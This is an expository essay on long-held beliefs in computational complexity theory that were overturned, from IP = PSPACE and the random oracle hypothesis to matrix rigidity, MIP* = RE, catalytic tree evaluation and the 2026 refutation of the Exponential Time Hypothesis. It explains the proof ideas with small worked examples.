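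The central idea was to replace a logical formula with a polynomial. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "not A" becomes 1 − A, and "A and B" becomes A × B. The formula "x or y" means "not (not x and not y)", so it becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which is x + y − xy. The polynomial agrees with the formula on zeros and ones. Its values over the four settings of x and y add up to 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of settings that satisfy the formula. But the polynomial also has values at other numbers, where the formula has no meaning, and the verifier can use these to catch false claims.

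Suppose the prover claims that three settings satisfy "x or y":

1. The prover sends what is left of the polynomial after adding up over y = 0 and y = 1, which is x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3, and they do (1 + 2).
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 7. At 7, x + 1 is 8, so the prover must now justify the claim that the original polynomial with x = 7 adds up to 8 over y = 0 and y = 1.
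3. The prover sends that polynomial, 7 − 6y. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 8, and they do (7 + 1).
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 4. The prover's polynomial gives 7 − 24 = −17. The verifier works out x + y − xy at x = 7 and y = 4 for itself, also gets −17, and accepts.

A prover that claims there are two satisfying settings can't send x + 1 in the first step, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It might send 2x, whose values add up to 2. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these two cross at x = 1. If the verifier picks x at random from a thousand numbers, there is a 99.9% chance that the lines differ there. If x is 7, the false line gives 14 instead of 8, so the prover has to defend another false claim. Unless the prover is lucky, it ends up with a false value that the verifier can check.

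Longer formulas give polynomials of higher degree, which can cross at more points. Babai's bound on the chance that a lie goes undetected is the length of the formula times the number of variables, divided by how many numbers the verifier can choose from. With a length of 1,000, 100 variables and 10¹² numbers, the chance is at most one in ten million. So in a hundred rounds the verifier can become almost certain that none of the 2¹⁰⁰ settings of the variables satisfies the formula.

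The formulas for PSPACE also contain phrases such as "for every x there is a y". Shamir turned "there is" into a sum and "for every" into a product. Each product can double the degree, so after 100 of them the polynomial could be too long to send. He avoided this by renaming the variables after each "for every", so that no variable passes through more than two products. The degree then grows only in proportion to the length of the formula.

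Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues explain in *Relativization* why this works in the real world but not in every oracle world. Each step of an ordinary machine depends only on the few symbols it is reading, so a short formula can describe the whole computation and be turned into a polynomial. A step that consults an oracle depends on an entire question and an arbitrary answer, which no short formula can describe in general.

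### The random oracle hypothesis

Fortnow and Sipser had specially constructed the oracle that misled people about IP. In 1981, Charles Bennett and John Gill had proposed a way to avoid such oracles, which was to decide each "yes" or "no" answer by a coin toss. An oracle made this way has no structure for one type of machine to exploit, so they conjectured that any relationship between classes that holds for a random oracle with probability 1 also holds without an oracle. This became known as the random oracle hypothesis.

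Theorists could prove results about random oracles, such as that P ≠ NP and NP ≠ coNP relative to almost every oracle. Most of these results agreed with what theorists already believed, which was one of the main reasons they trusted the method. But if they trusted it because it confirmed their beliefs, they couldn't also count its results as independent support for those beliefs.

Bennett and Gill proved early on that P = BPP for almost every oracle, when most theorists apparently thought the two classes were different. Expert opinion later shifted to agree with this result, and nearly all of the experts in Gasarch's third poll believed that P = BPP. Nobody has proved it, so we don't know whether the random oracle method gave the right answer here.

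Stuart Kurtz published simple counterexamples to the hypothesis in 1982, and Gasarch wrote another in a technical report in 1985. According to Hartmanis and colleagues, theorists did not find Kurtz's examples compelling enough to reject the hypothesis. Some of the early counterexamples relied on rather artificial classes.

IP = PSPACE led to a counterexample that was much harder to dismiss. In 1990 two groups independently proved that IP ≠ PSPACE for almost every oracle, and Chang and colleagues published the joint paper in a journal in 1994. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether the number of n-bit strings to which the oracle answers "yes" is odd. A machine with polynomial memory can solve this by asking about all 2ⁿ strings one after another and tracking the parity, but a verifier doesn't have time to do so. If n is 100 and the verifier can ask a million questions, the average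 chance that it asks about a particular string is less than one in 10²⁴.

Changing the oracle's answer on a single string that the verifier almost never asks about flips the correct parity but hardly changes the verifier's behaviour, because the prover can keep to the same strategy. The verifier must therefore be wrong for at least one of the two oracles. Pairing up all the oracles in this way shows that the verifier is wrong for nearly half of them at this length. The proof uses the weaker bound that it is right for at most two thirds. Over 50 lengths chosen far enough apart, the chance that it is right every time is less than two in a billion, and over all lengths it is zero. The paper extends the argument to show that coNP is not contained in IP for almost every oracle.

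"The Random Oracle Hypothesis Is False" also shows that using random oracles to predict how classes are related is sensitive to how the classes are defined. IPP is the class of problems a verifier can handle if it only needs to accept with probability above one half for "yes" and below one half for "no", by any margin. It equals PSPACE for every oracle. To check a long computation, the verifier asks the prover for the machine's state at the midpoint, tosses a coin to choose one half, and repeats until a single step is left, which it checks with at most one question to the oracle. If the computation is false, the verifier has a tiny chance of finding a false step, which is enough. Without an oracle, IP, IPP and PSPACE are all equal. With a random oracle, IPP still equals PSPACE but IP does not, so the prediction is right for IPP and wrong for IP.

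Arora and Safra proved in 1992 that every problem in NP has proofs that a verifier can check by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. Hartmanis and colleagues note that this too is false relative to almost every oracle.

Theorists had also used oracles to judge which problems were within reach. In 1984 John Hopcroft wrote that "No problem that has been relativized in two conflicting ways has yet been solved", meaning problems like P versus NP, on which different oracles give opposite answers. Hartmanis and colleagues found a counterexample in Hopcroft's own work that nobody had treated as one. In 1977 Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant had proved that a machine can do more with a given amount of memory than with the same amount of time, and there is an oracle for which this is false.

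Relativization remained a barrier to proofs, but after 1990 the theorem that P ≠ NP relative to almost every oracle was no longer good evidence that P ≠ NP.

### What do the cases have in common?

In all three cases, specialists underestimated a model of computation, and all three involve counting. Barrington's programs compare the number of ones with n/2, Immerman's machine counts the points it can reach, and the verifier checks the number of satisfying settings. *Structure of Complexity Classes* (1988), a survey written before the results on IP, already noted that hierarchies were collapsing and that counting techniques were central.

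These cases do not show that theorists generally underestimate computers. If theorists had overestimated them just as often, most of those mistakes would not have come to light, because lower bounds are so hard to prove. Chang and colleagues pointed out that the results on interactive proofs showed classes to be equal, and that for many of the remaining questions, including P versus NP, theorists expected the classes to be different.

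Two of the beliefs also lasted partly because they discouraged people from testing them. Hardly anyone worked on Kuroda's question, and Fortnow and Sipser's oracle deterred attempts to find stronger interactive proofs. Once Nisan had shown that the obstacle could be avoided, many people quickly tried to prove IP = PSPACE. Babai thought a dozen was probably a modest underestimate of their number.

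None of the sources gives a probability for any of these beliefs, so nobody can score them as forecasts. The belief that NL ≠ coNL was probably the most widespread, but it rested on little work. Babai had called the weakness of IP only "plausible". These surprises are a reason for some doubt about P ≠ NP, but that belief rests on far more failed attempts to refute it than any of the overturned beliefs did.

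## Which structural beliefs have fallen since 2016?

In 2016 two researchers showed that a favourite tool for proving circuit lower bounds could not work as planned. By 2025 theorists had also overturned long-held beliefs about entangled provers and about how much memory a computation needs, and had discovered that two of their conjectures contradict each other. These results count against Fortnow's 2018 argument that the big surprises in complexity theory all came in the two decades after 1971.

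### A matrix that was supposed to be rigid

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows from which you can build all the others by scaling and adding. A matrix is rigid if you must change many of its entries to lower its rank substantially. Leslie Valiant introduced rigidity in 1977 to prove lower bounds for circuits that multiply a list of n numbers by a fixed n × n matrix. He showed that no circuit with about n additions and depth about log n can do this if, for some ε > 0, lowering the matrix's rank to about n/log log n requires changing more than n^(1+ε) entries. Random matrices almost always require that many changes, but nobody has proved that a particular matrix does.

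Researchers studied the Walsh–Hadamard matrix more than any other candidate. Each row and each column corresponds to a string of bits, and an entry is −1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 1 otherwise. The 4 × 4 version has the rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Any two different rows are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their corresponding entries add up to zero. According to *Probabilistic Rank and Matrix Rigidity* (Alman and Williams, 2016), people believed the matrix was rigid because of this property, and several papers assumed nothing else about it.

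Theorists already knew that N changes are enough to halve the rank of any N × N version. In the 4 × 4 version, for example, subtracting 2 from each diagonal entry makes the first row (−1, 1, 1, 1) and the last row (1, −1, −1, −1), which is −1 times the first. The second and third rows now add up to −2 times the first, so two rows determine the other two and the rank falls from 4 to 2. But people expected that lowering the rank much further would take far more changes.

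Alman and Williams proved that it doesn't. For every small ε > 0, changing N^ε entries in each row lowers the rank below N^(1−δ), for some δ > 0 that depends on ε. This is far below the N/log log N that Valiant's method requires. *Recent Progress on Matrix Rigidity* (2020) describes the main idea, which is to approximate the matrix by a polynomial with few terms. With N = 2ⁿ, the argument goes as follows:

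1. The entry for two n-bit strings depends only on their overlap, the number of positions where both have a 1. The overlap is usually near n/4, and rarely close to 0 or much above n/2.
2. A polynomial of degree d can take any values we like at d + 1 points. One of degree slightly below n/2 can therefore give the correct entry for every overlap except those close to 0 or well above n/2.
3. Each term of this polynomial is a part that depends only on the row times a part that depends only on the column, so it adds at most 1 to the rank. Because the degree is below n/2, there are at most N^(1−δ) terms.
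4. The remaining errors are in a few unusual rows and columns, which we can correct at a small cost in rank, and in a few entries of each other row. Those few entries are the ones that we change.

Alman and Williams concluded from the theorem that rigidity is too coarse a measure to explain why the Walsh–Hadamard transform is hard. They were not persuaded that the transform has small circuits.

Other candidates for rigidity soon failed too. In *Fourier and Circulant Matrices are Not Rigid*, Dvir and Liu (2019) showed that the matrix of the Fourier transform is not rigid, and neither are matrices in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. They cited a paper in preparation by László Babai and Bohdan Kivva, "Matrix rigidity: More conjectures refuted". According to *Low Rank Matrix Rigidity* (2025), Alman later extended the upper bounds on rigidity to every family of matrices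 built, like the Walsh–Hadamard family, by repeatedly combining a small matrix with itself.

In *Superlogarithmic-Rank Matrix Rigidity for the Walsh-Hadamard Transform*, Alman (2026) notes that he and Kevin Rao used the lack of rigidity to build smaller circuits for the Walsh–Hadamard and Fourier transforms. He also shows that the Walsh–Hadamard matrix is rigid at much lower ranks. Modulo 3, changing 1% of its entries cannot lower the rank to (log N)²/80 or below when N is large. Such results matter for communication complexity, but they don't help with Valiant's circuits.

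In November 2026 OpenAI announced a circuit lower bound of the sort Valiant wanted. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports an algorithm that computes the Fourier transform in about n√(log n) steps instead of n log n, and a proof that no linear circuit can do better. If the proof holds, theorists were right that the transform needs circuits of more than linear size, but the reason can't be the one they expected, that its matrix is rigid in Valiant's sense.

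### Provers who share entanglement

A verifier who can question two provers separately can check every problem in NEXP, which is thought to be more than it could check with one prover. MIP* is the class of problems such a verifier can check if the provers share quantum entanglement, which lets them coordinate better but not send each other messages. In one game, the verifier sends each prover a random bit and each sends a bit back. The provers win if their answers differ when both questions are 1 and agree otherwise. They can win about 85% of the time with entanglement, compared with at most 75% without it, which they can reach by always answering 0.

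Entanglement could help honest provers to prove more or dishonest ones to cheat, so it was not obvious whether MIP* would be larger or smaller than the class without entanglement. After a series of partial results, Ji, Natarajan and colleagues proved in *MIP\*=RE* (2020) that MIP* equals RE, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can confirm in finite time, however long. RE contains the halting problem, so two entangled provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier that a program eventually stops, even if running it would take longer than the age of the universe.

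The proof relies on compressing games. It starts with a list of games based on a given program. The provers can always win game n if the program stops within n steps, and otherwise can win at most half the time. Compression turns this list into a new one whose game n has the same property for 2ⁿ steps, while the verifier's work stays small. Game 5 covers 5 steps at first, 32 after one compression and about 4.3 billion after two. A self-referential construction has the same effect as infinitely many compressions and gives a single game that the provers can always win exactly when the program eventually stops.

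The result overturned a claim by the mathematical physicist Boris Tsirelson. Provers who can't communicate can be described either as each having a separate quantum system or as sharing one system on which the order of their measurements makes no difference. Tsirelson claimed that the two descriptions allow the same correlations, at least in the limit. Others later pointed out that this was not obvious, and it became an open problem.

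*The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) explains why MIP* = RE refutes the claim. Suppose the two descriptions were equivalent, and take a game that the provers can either always win or win at most half the time. A computer could run two searches at once, one through larger and larger separate systems for a strategy that wins more than half the time, and the other for a proof that no strategy on a shared system always wins. One search would have to succeed, and by MIP* = RE the computer could then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

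Earlier work had linked Tsirelson's problem to a conjecture in pure mathematics, Alain Connes's 1976 suggestion that a large family of infinite-dimensional algebras could all be approximated by finite matrices, so that conjecture fell too. *Undecidability and incompleteness in quantum information theory and operator algebras* (2024) calls the question arguably one of the most famous in its field. Connes had evidence from important examples, such as an algebra built from the free group, but his suggestion was closer to a remark than a prediction. Confidence in Tsirelson's claim had weakened before 2020, because William Slofstra had shown that some closely related sets of correlations differ.

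The 2020 paper also contained the conjecture that provers with a shared system can handle exactly the problems whose "no" answers a computer can confirm in a finite time. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) proves it. According to the 2024 survey, the ideas behind MIP* = RE had just been used to refute the Aldous–Lyons conjecture in probability theory. In August 2026, OpenAI announced results on ten problems, including another of Connes's conjectures, that certain groups are determined by their algebras. The blogger thezvi warned in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the accompanying Lean proofs did not guarantee that all ten results proved what they claimed.

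### Tree Evaluation and memory that is already full

In 2012 Stephen Cook and four colleagues proposed a problem, Tree Evaluation, that they hoped would separate P from the classes of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. The input is a tree in which each leaf holds a string of b bits and each other node holds a table giving its b-bit value for every combination of its children's values. The task is to find the value at the root. Working up from the leaves takes polynomial time. The obvious way to save memory is to evaluate one branch at a time, but this still means storing some values at every level, because the results of finished branches must be kept while their neighbours are evaluated.

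Stephen Cook and his colleagues conjectured that Tree Evaluation is not in NL, meaning that even a machine that can guess needs more than logarithmic memory to solve it. In 2024 his son James Cook and Ian Mertz found an algorithm that uses only slightly more than logarithmic memory, about log n × log log n for an input of length n. For a tree of height 100 with two children per node and 100-bit values, log₂ n is about 300. Ignoring constant factors, the obvious method needs about 20,000 bits and the new one about 1,000.

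The new algorithm reuses memory that already holds other data. Suppose three one-bit registers A, B and C hold values that we must not lose, and we want to add the product of two bits x and y to C. We can add x to A or y to B, but we have no empty register. Addition is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0, and adding the same bit twice changes nothing. The table shows what happens when x and y are both 1 and A, B and C start at 1, 0 and 1.

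| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Add A × B to C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Add x to A, then A × B to C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Add y to B, then A × B to C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add x to A, then A × B to C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Add y to B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A and B are back to their original values, and C has changed by x × y = 1. This works for any starting values. The four products we add to C are ab, (a + x)b, (a + x)(b + y) and a(b + y). In their expanded sum, every term except xy appears an even number of times and cancels. Barrington's five-state programs rely on the same kind of doing and undoing.

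In a tree, x and y are the values of the two branches below a node. To add x to A, we run the same procedure one level down, using B and C as workspace. B and C already hold data, but the procedure restores their contents. We can therefore use the same three registers for the whole tree, plus a record at each level of which step we have reached.

This saves no space with one-bit values, because the note is as long as the value it replaces, but it saves a lot with 100-bit values. Cook and Mertz write each table as a polynomial and combine many evaluations of it, so that the unwanted terms cancel as they do above. With d children per node, the note at each level needs only about log(db) bits. The procedure takes more time, however, because it evaluates the same branches repeatedly.

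Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, reports that these algorithms have made people very sceptical of the 2012 conjecture. The conjecture is still open because log n × log log n space is more than log n space. *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (2026) comes closer to refuting it, with a polynomial-time algorithm that uses a logarithmic amount of free memory and borrows a slightly larger amount of memory that is already full.

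### How much memory does a long computation need?

A machine that runs for t steps can't use more than about t cells of memory. In 1975 Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed that memory proportional to t/log t is always enough, and nobody improved on this for fifty years. Williams writes that theorists seem to have believed for decades that no method could reduce it to t^(1−ε) for any ε > 0. Sipser in 1988, and Nisan and Wigderson in 1994, assumed this in results about removing randomness from algorithms.

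Williams proved that any computation that takes t steps on a multitape Turing machine can be done with memory proportional to √(t log t). The earlier bound was t/log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the earlier bound is about 25 billion and the new one is about 6 million. A multitape Turing machine is a standard model in which memory is a few long tapes and the machine moves at most one cell along each tape per step.

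His proof turns the computation into a Tree Evaluation problem. He divides the t steps into blocks of b steps. In one block the machine can move at most b cells along any tape, so it uses only a few stretches of tape about b cells long. To work out what happened in a block, we need the machine's state at the end of the previous block and the contents of those stretches when the machine last left them. Each of these comes from an earlier block. Putting the final block at the root, the blocks it depends on below it, and so on gives a tree, in which the same block may appear many times.

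This tree has at most about t/b levels, a fixed number of children per node and values of about b bits. The obvious method would store b bits at each level, or about t bits in total, which saves nothing. The Cook–Mertz algorithm needs about b + (t/b) log b bits. Increasing the block size b raises the first term and lowers the second, so the total is smallest when b is about √(t log t).

We don't know in advance which blocks depend on which, because the machine's movements depend on the input, so Williams tries every possible pattern of movements. For each block, he needs to record only whether the machine ends one stretch to the left, one to the right or in the same place on each tape, which takes a few bits. If the pattern is wrong, some node detects the mismatch and passes a failure signal up to the root.

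The simulation saves memory but takes so much more time that it has no practical use. It did, however, lead to progress on P versus PSPACE. We already know that some problems need nearly all of a given amount of memory. If a fast algorithm solved one of them, Williams's simulation would turn it into an algorithm that uses too little memory. So some problems solvable in memory n need nearly n² time on these machines, where the best previous bounds for general models were about n log n. Proving P ≠ PSPACE would require a problem in PSPACE that needs more than n^k time for every k. This would follow if the simulation's memory use could be reduced to t^ε for every ε > 0.

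The old belief survives for computers that can jump to any memory address in one step, because Williams's method depends on the machine moving through memory gradually. Nisan and Wigderson's result also follows from a weaker assumption, which is still open and which Williams thinks his methods almost certainly cannot settle.

Williams thinks it was lucky that Cook and Mertz published first. If someone had found his reduction earlier, he writes, the community, himself included, would probably have treated it as a barrier to better algorithms for Tree Evaluation. Such an algorithm would have improved on a fifty-year-old bound, so people might have stopped looking. Oracle results deterred work on interactive proofs in the 1980s in much the same way.

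*Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) shows how to simulate long computations with less free memory than Williams's method needs, by also borrowing memory that already holds data. An earlier preprint, *TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[O(√t)] via Tree Height Compression* (2025), claims in its title to remove the logarithmic factor from his bound, but the 2026 paper still compares its result with Williams's.

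### Two conjectures that cannot both be true

In 1994, Volker Strassen conjectured that a large family of algebraic computations is about as easy as possible. This is called the asymptotic rank conjecture. Each of these computations corresponds to a tensor, which is a three-dimensional grid of numbers. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of simple pieces that add up to it, and measures how many multiplications the computation needs. For example, multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices corresponds to a 4 × 4 × 4 tensor of rank 7, and Strassen found a method with seven multiplications in 1969.

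Combining n copies of a c × c × c tensor gives one with sides of length cⁿ. Strassen conjectured that, under mild conditions, the rank of the result is barely more than cⁿ. The tensor for multiplying 2 × 2 matrices has c = 4, so multiplying two 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ matrices would take barely more than 4ⁿ multiplications, about one for each entry of the answer. The exponent of matrix multiplication would then be 2.

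Cygan and colleagues stated the set cover conjecture in 2015. It concerns the hardness of solving set cover exactly, which means deciding whether some t of the given sets cover all n elements. Simple algorithms take about 2ⁿ steps. The conjecture is that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm can solve the problem in about 2⁽¹⁻ᵋ⁾ⁿ steps, even when every set has at most k elements.

Björklund and Kaski (2023) proved that the asymptotic rank conjecture and the set cover conjecture cannot both be true. Their main task is to decide whether three sets, one from each of three large families, partition the n elements. The algorithm handles the elements in groups of three. Each element goes to one of the three sets, so there are 27 ways to divide a group. The corresponding tensor is 8 × 8 × 8, and the running time grows by a factor of 8 per group, which gives 2ⁿ in total.

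Björklund and Kaski delete three of the 27 ways, after which the tensor fits into a 7 × 7 × 7 grid. If the asymptotic rank conjecture is true, each group then multiplies the running time by about 7. The algorithm misses any solution that uses a deleted way, but if we shuffle the elements at random, a solution survives with probability about 24/27 per group. Repeating the algorithm to make up for this raises the factor per group to 7 × 27/24 = 7.875. This is less than 8, so the set cover conjecture would be false.

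Their algorithm applies this saving only to a small share of the elements and lowers the base from 2 to about 1.99999. A month later, Pratt (2023), in *A stronger connection between the asymptotic rank conjecture and the set cover conjecture*, gave a shorter proof that lowers it to about 1.89. Before October 2023, someone could have given each conjecture a 60% chance without noticing that these probabilities were inconsistent. The conjectures came from different parts of the field and had coexisted for eight years.

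For a time nobody knew whether the set cover conjecture or Strassen's asymptotic rank conjecture was wrong. In January 2026 *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) suggested that the link between them might lead either to faster algorithms for set cover or to evidence against Strassen's conjecture. On 24 November OpenAI published a proof, written by an unnamed internal model, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Any exponent above 2 refutes Strassen's conjecture. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the proof shows that faster matrix multiplication would give impossibly small circuits for checking that several lists contain no repeated items.

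If it is correct, this lower bound shows that theorists had overestimated what algorithms can do, the opposite of their mistake in the other cases. The claim is still provisional. The Russian report says that the paper allows division but the Lean proof covers only circuits without it, and that no independent check had been announced. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* adds that the preprint is 111 pages long and that OpenAI had withdrawn three papers in October over a sign error.

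The news outlets also disagree about the exponent of the algorithm that is supposed to match the lower bound. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* says OpenAI reached an exponent of 9/4 on 2 October, whereas NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* gives the October figure as 2.371177. Whether Strassen's conjecture is false depends only on the lower bound.

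A refutation of Strassen's conjecture would not prove the set cover conjecture. Strassen's conjecture could fail for matrix multiplication but hold for the 7 × 7 × 7 tensor that Björklund and Kaski used, and then set cover would still have a faster algorithm. The set cover conjecture has also lost some support, because Cygan and colleagues had conjectured that it follows from SETH, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026.

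## How was the Exponential Time Hypothesis overturned in 2026?

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Theorists had spent 27 years proving results on the assumption that no such algorithm exists.

### What did ETH and SETH claim?

For each clause width k, let sₖ be the greatest lower bound of the numbers c for which some algorithm decides every k-SAT formula with n variables in about 2^(cn) steps. Trying every setting of the variables takes about 2^n steps, so sₖ is at most 1. Since 2-SAT is in P, s₂ is 0. The value of sₖ never decreases as k grows, because an algorithm for wide clauses also handles narrow ones.

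ETH is the claim that s₃ is above 0. SETH is the claim that sₖ approaches 1 as k grows.

Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions Monien and Speckenmeyer's 1985 algorithm, which takes about 1.618^n steps on 3-SAT, so s₃ is at most 0.694. Randomised algorithms later brought this down to about 0.39, but they all got slower as clauses got wider. Uwe Schöning's 1999 algorithm, for example, starts from a random assignment, then repeatedly picks an unsatisfied clause and flips one of its variables at random. If it hasn't found a solution after 3n flips, it starts again. Its rate is 0.42 for k = 3, 0.85 for k = 10 and 0.99 for k = 100. The other leading algorithms lost their advantage over brute force in the same way, which made SETH plausible.

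According to *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), the original ETH is false if every rate c above 0 can be achieved, even if each rate needs a different algorithm. Some theorists also use a version that rules out a single algorithm whose rate falls towards 0 as formulas grow. The October algorithms refute both versions.

### Sparsification

To apply ETH to another problem, theorists translate 3-SAT into it. ETH is stated in terms of the number of variables, but the size of the translated problem usually depends on the number of clauses. A formula with 1,000 variables can have 1.3 billion different three-part clauses. The translation to the clique problem makes three points per clause, so it could produce a network of 4 billion points. Even an algorithm that solved clique on N points in 2^(√N) steps would then need about 2^63,000 steps, far more than the 2^1,000 needed to try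 every setting of the variables, so it would not contradict ETH.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane solved this problem with the sparsification lemma. For any ε > 0, it turns a k-SAT formula with n variables into at most 2^(εn) formulas on the same variables, each with at most Cn clauses, where C depends on k and ε but not on n. The original formula has a solution exactly when at least one of the new ones does.

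We look for a piece that many clauses share. Suppose that 50 clauses contain x: (x or a₁ or b₁), (x or a₂ or b₂) and so on. A solution either makes x true, which satisfies all 50, or makes x false and must then satisfy (a₁ or b₁), (a₂ or b₂) and the rest. So we make two formulas, one with the single clause "x" in place of the 50 and one with the 50 shorter clauses. We repeat this until no piece appears in too many clauses. The hard part is showing that this makes at most 2^(εn) formulas.

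Suppose s₃ is 0.2 and ε is 0.1. Sparsification then gives 2^(0.1n) formulas, and the clique translation turns each into a network with at most 3Cn points. If clique had a subexponential algorithm, then for large enough n it would solve each network in 2^(0.05n) steps, for a total of 2^(0.15n). That is less than the 2^(0.2n) that 3-SAT needs, so clique has no such algorithm if ETH is true.

This made ETH easy to apply. Most NP-hardness proofs already contained a translation from 3-SAT, so theorists only had to check how much it enlarged the input. The resulting bounds often matched the best known algorithms. For many problems on planar networks, for example, the translation squares the input size, so ETH rules out algorithms much faster than 2^(√n), and algorithms about that fast exist.

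Sparsification also links the rates to each other, because we can rewrite a sparse k-SAT formula as a 3-SAT formula by adding a number of new variables proportional to n. If s₃ is 0, then every sₖ is 0. Under SETH, the rates would approach 1 as k grows, but they are all 0.

### How far did theorists trust ETH?

Without a poll on ETH, the best evidence of theorists' confidence in it is how they used it. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on it, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, which relays an article in WIRED, reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara thought about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look.

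But a theorem that begins "if ETH is true" is correct whether or not its author believes ETH. In *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, Fischer (2026) writes that theorists use such hypotheses to mark the limits of known algorithms. If a faster algorithm for one problem would refute a hypothesis, researchers should try to refute the hypothesis first. On this view, the 800 papers are weak evidence of how probable their authors thought ETH was.

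Some theorists drew conclusions from ETH, and at least one of those conclusions was wrong. Cluster Editing is the problem of adding or removing at most k links to split a network into separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Cao and Chen conjectured that it has an algorithm subexponential in k. Others soon refuted this conjecture by assuming ETH, as *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) recounts. The paper then proves Cao and Chen right by converting any fast algorithm for 3-SAT into one for Cluster Editing.

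Williams was the best-known doubter. He gave P ≠ NP only an 80% chance of being true, and he had proved in 2016 that a randomised checker, given a suitable written proof, can confirm in about 2^(n/2) steps that a formula has no solution. This refuted a version of SETH about checking such proofs, though not SETH itself, and showed that the 2^n barrier was weaker than many had assumed.

### Two proofs on the same day

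Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal model found its proof on 16 October and the company checked it in Lean the next day. OpenAI's paper lists the company as its only author. Anthropic published its own proof a few hours after OpenAI's announcement and said its model had also found it on 16 October. Impagliazzo told reporters that the coincidence was a complete shock.

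Both algorithms count the solutions of a k-SAT formula, for any fixed k, in

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps. OpenAI's is deterministic and uses only a polynomial amount of memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent is still 66% of n for 2^100 variables and 13% for 2^10,000. The percentage falls towards 0, which is what refutes ETH, but it falls extremely slowly.

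### How do the algorithms work?

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes the structure of Anthropic's algorithm in detail. The algorithm reduces 3-SAT to a type of sum. In outline, we divide the formula among K groups and let each pair of groups share a string of bits, which carries the values of the variables. Each group has a table that gives 1 if its bits satisfy its part of the formula and 0 otherwise. For each choice of all the shared bits, we multiply the K table entries. The sum of these products is the number of solutions.

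Trying every choice of the S shared bits takes 2^S steps. Combining the tables in a good order is faster. Fischer shows why order matters with a small example. Multiplying one sum of 1,000 products by another takes 2,001 multiplications if we do the additions first, but more than a million if we expand the brackets. For large K, however, any single order for the sums that come from 3-SAT takes at least about 2^(4S/9) steps.

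Anthropic's algorithm gets further by splitting the sum into pieces, some added and some subtracted, and choosing a different order for each piece. Fischer uses a simple identity of this kind, which also appears in an appendix to Anthropic's paper. Instead of

u₁₁v₁₁ + u₁₂v₁₂ + u₂₁v₂₁ + u₂₂v₂₂,

we can calculate

u₁₁v₁₁ + u₁₂v₂₁ + u₂₁v₁₂ + u₂₂v₂₂ + (u₁₂ − u₂₁)(v₁₂ − v₂₁).

If the u's are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the v's are 5, 6, 7, 8, the first line is 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70. In the second, the swapped products add up to 5 + 14 + 18 + 32 = 69 and the correction is (−1)(−1) = 1, so the total is again 70. The second line helps because each u and v in Fischer's algorithm is itself a product of tables, and the swapped terms can share work. This reduces four subproblems to three, two for the swapped products and one for the correction, although their tables are larger. With ten index values instead of two,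 100 subproblems become 55.

Anthropic's algorithm rewrites in levels. Each level handles the square of the number of groups handled by the level below, so ℓ levels handle 2^(2^ℓ) groups. Each level also divides the exponent by √2, so ten levels handle 2^1,024 groups and reduce the exponent from S to S/32. For K groups, the exponent is S/√(log₂ K), which gives the √log n in the running time. The log log n comes from the logarithm of the number of clauses per variable that sparsification leaves.

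OpenAI's approach differs from Anthropic's in detail, though Fischer considers the underlying idea similar. Cook quotes a simplified version of it that Shiva Kintali posted on the day of the announcement. This version combines sparsification with a limit on how often each variable occurs and two algebraic steps, called spectral replacement and rational interpolation.

### Who has checked the proofs?

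OpenAI and Anthropic both published Lean proofs. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's proof certifies a slightly slower running time than OpenAI claims in its paper, though still fast enough to refute ETH. Anthropic's proof evidently models the algorithm as a Turing machine, since Majdoddin mentions that machine's running time. A Lean proof guarantees only the statement as encoded, so people still have to check that the encoded definitions of "3-SAT" and "running time" are correct.

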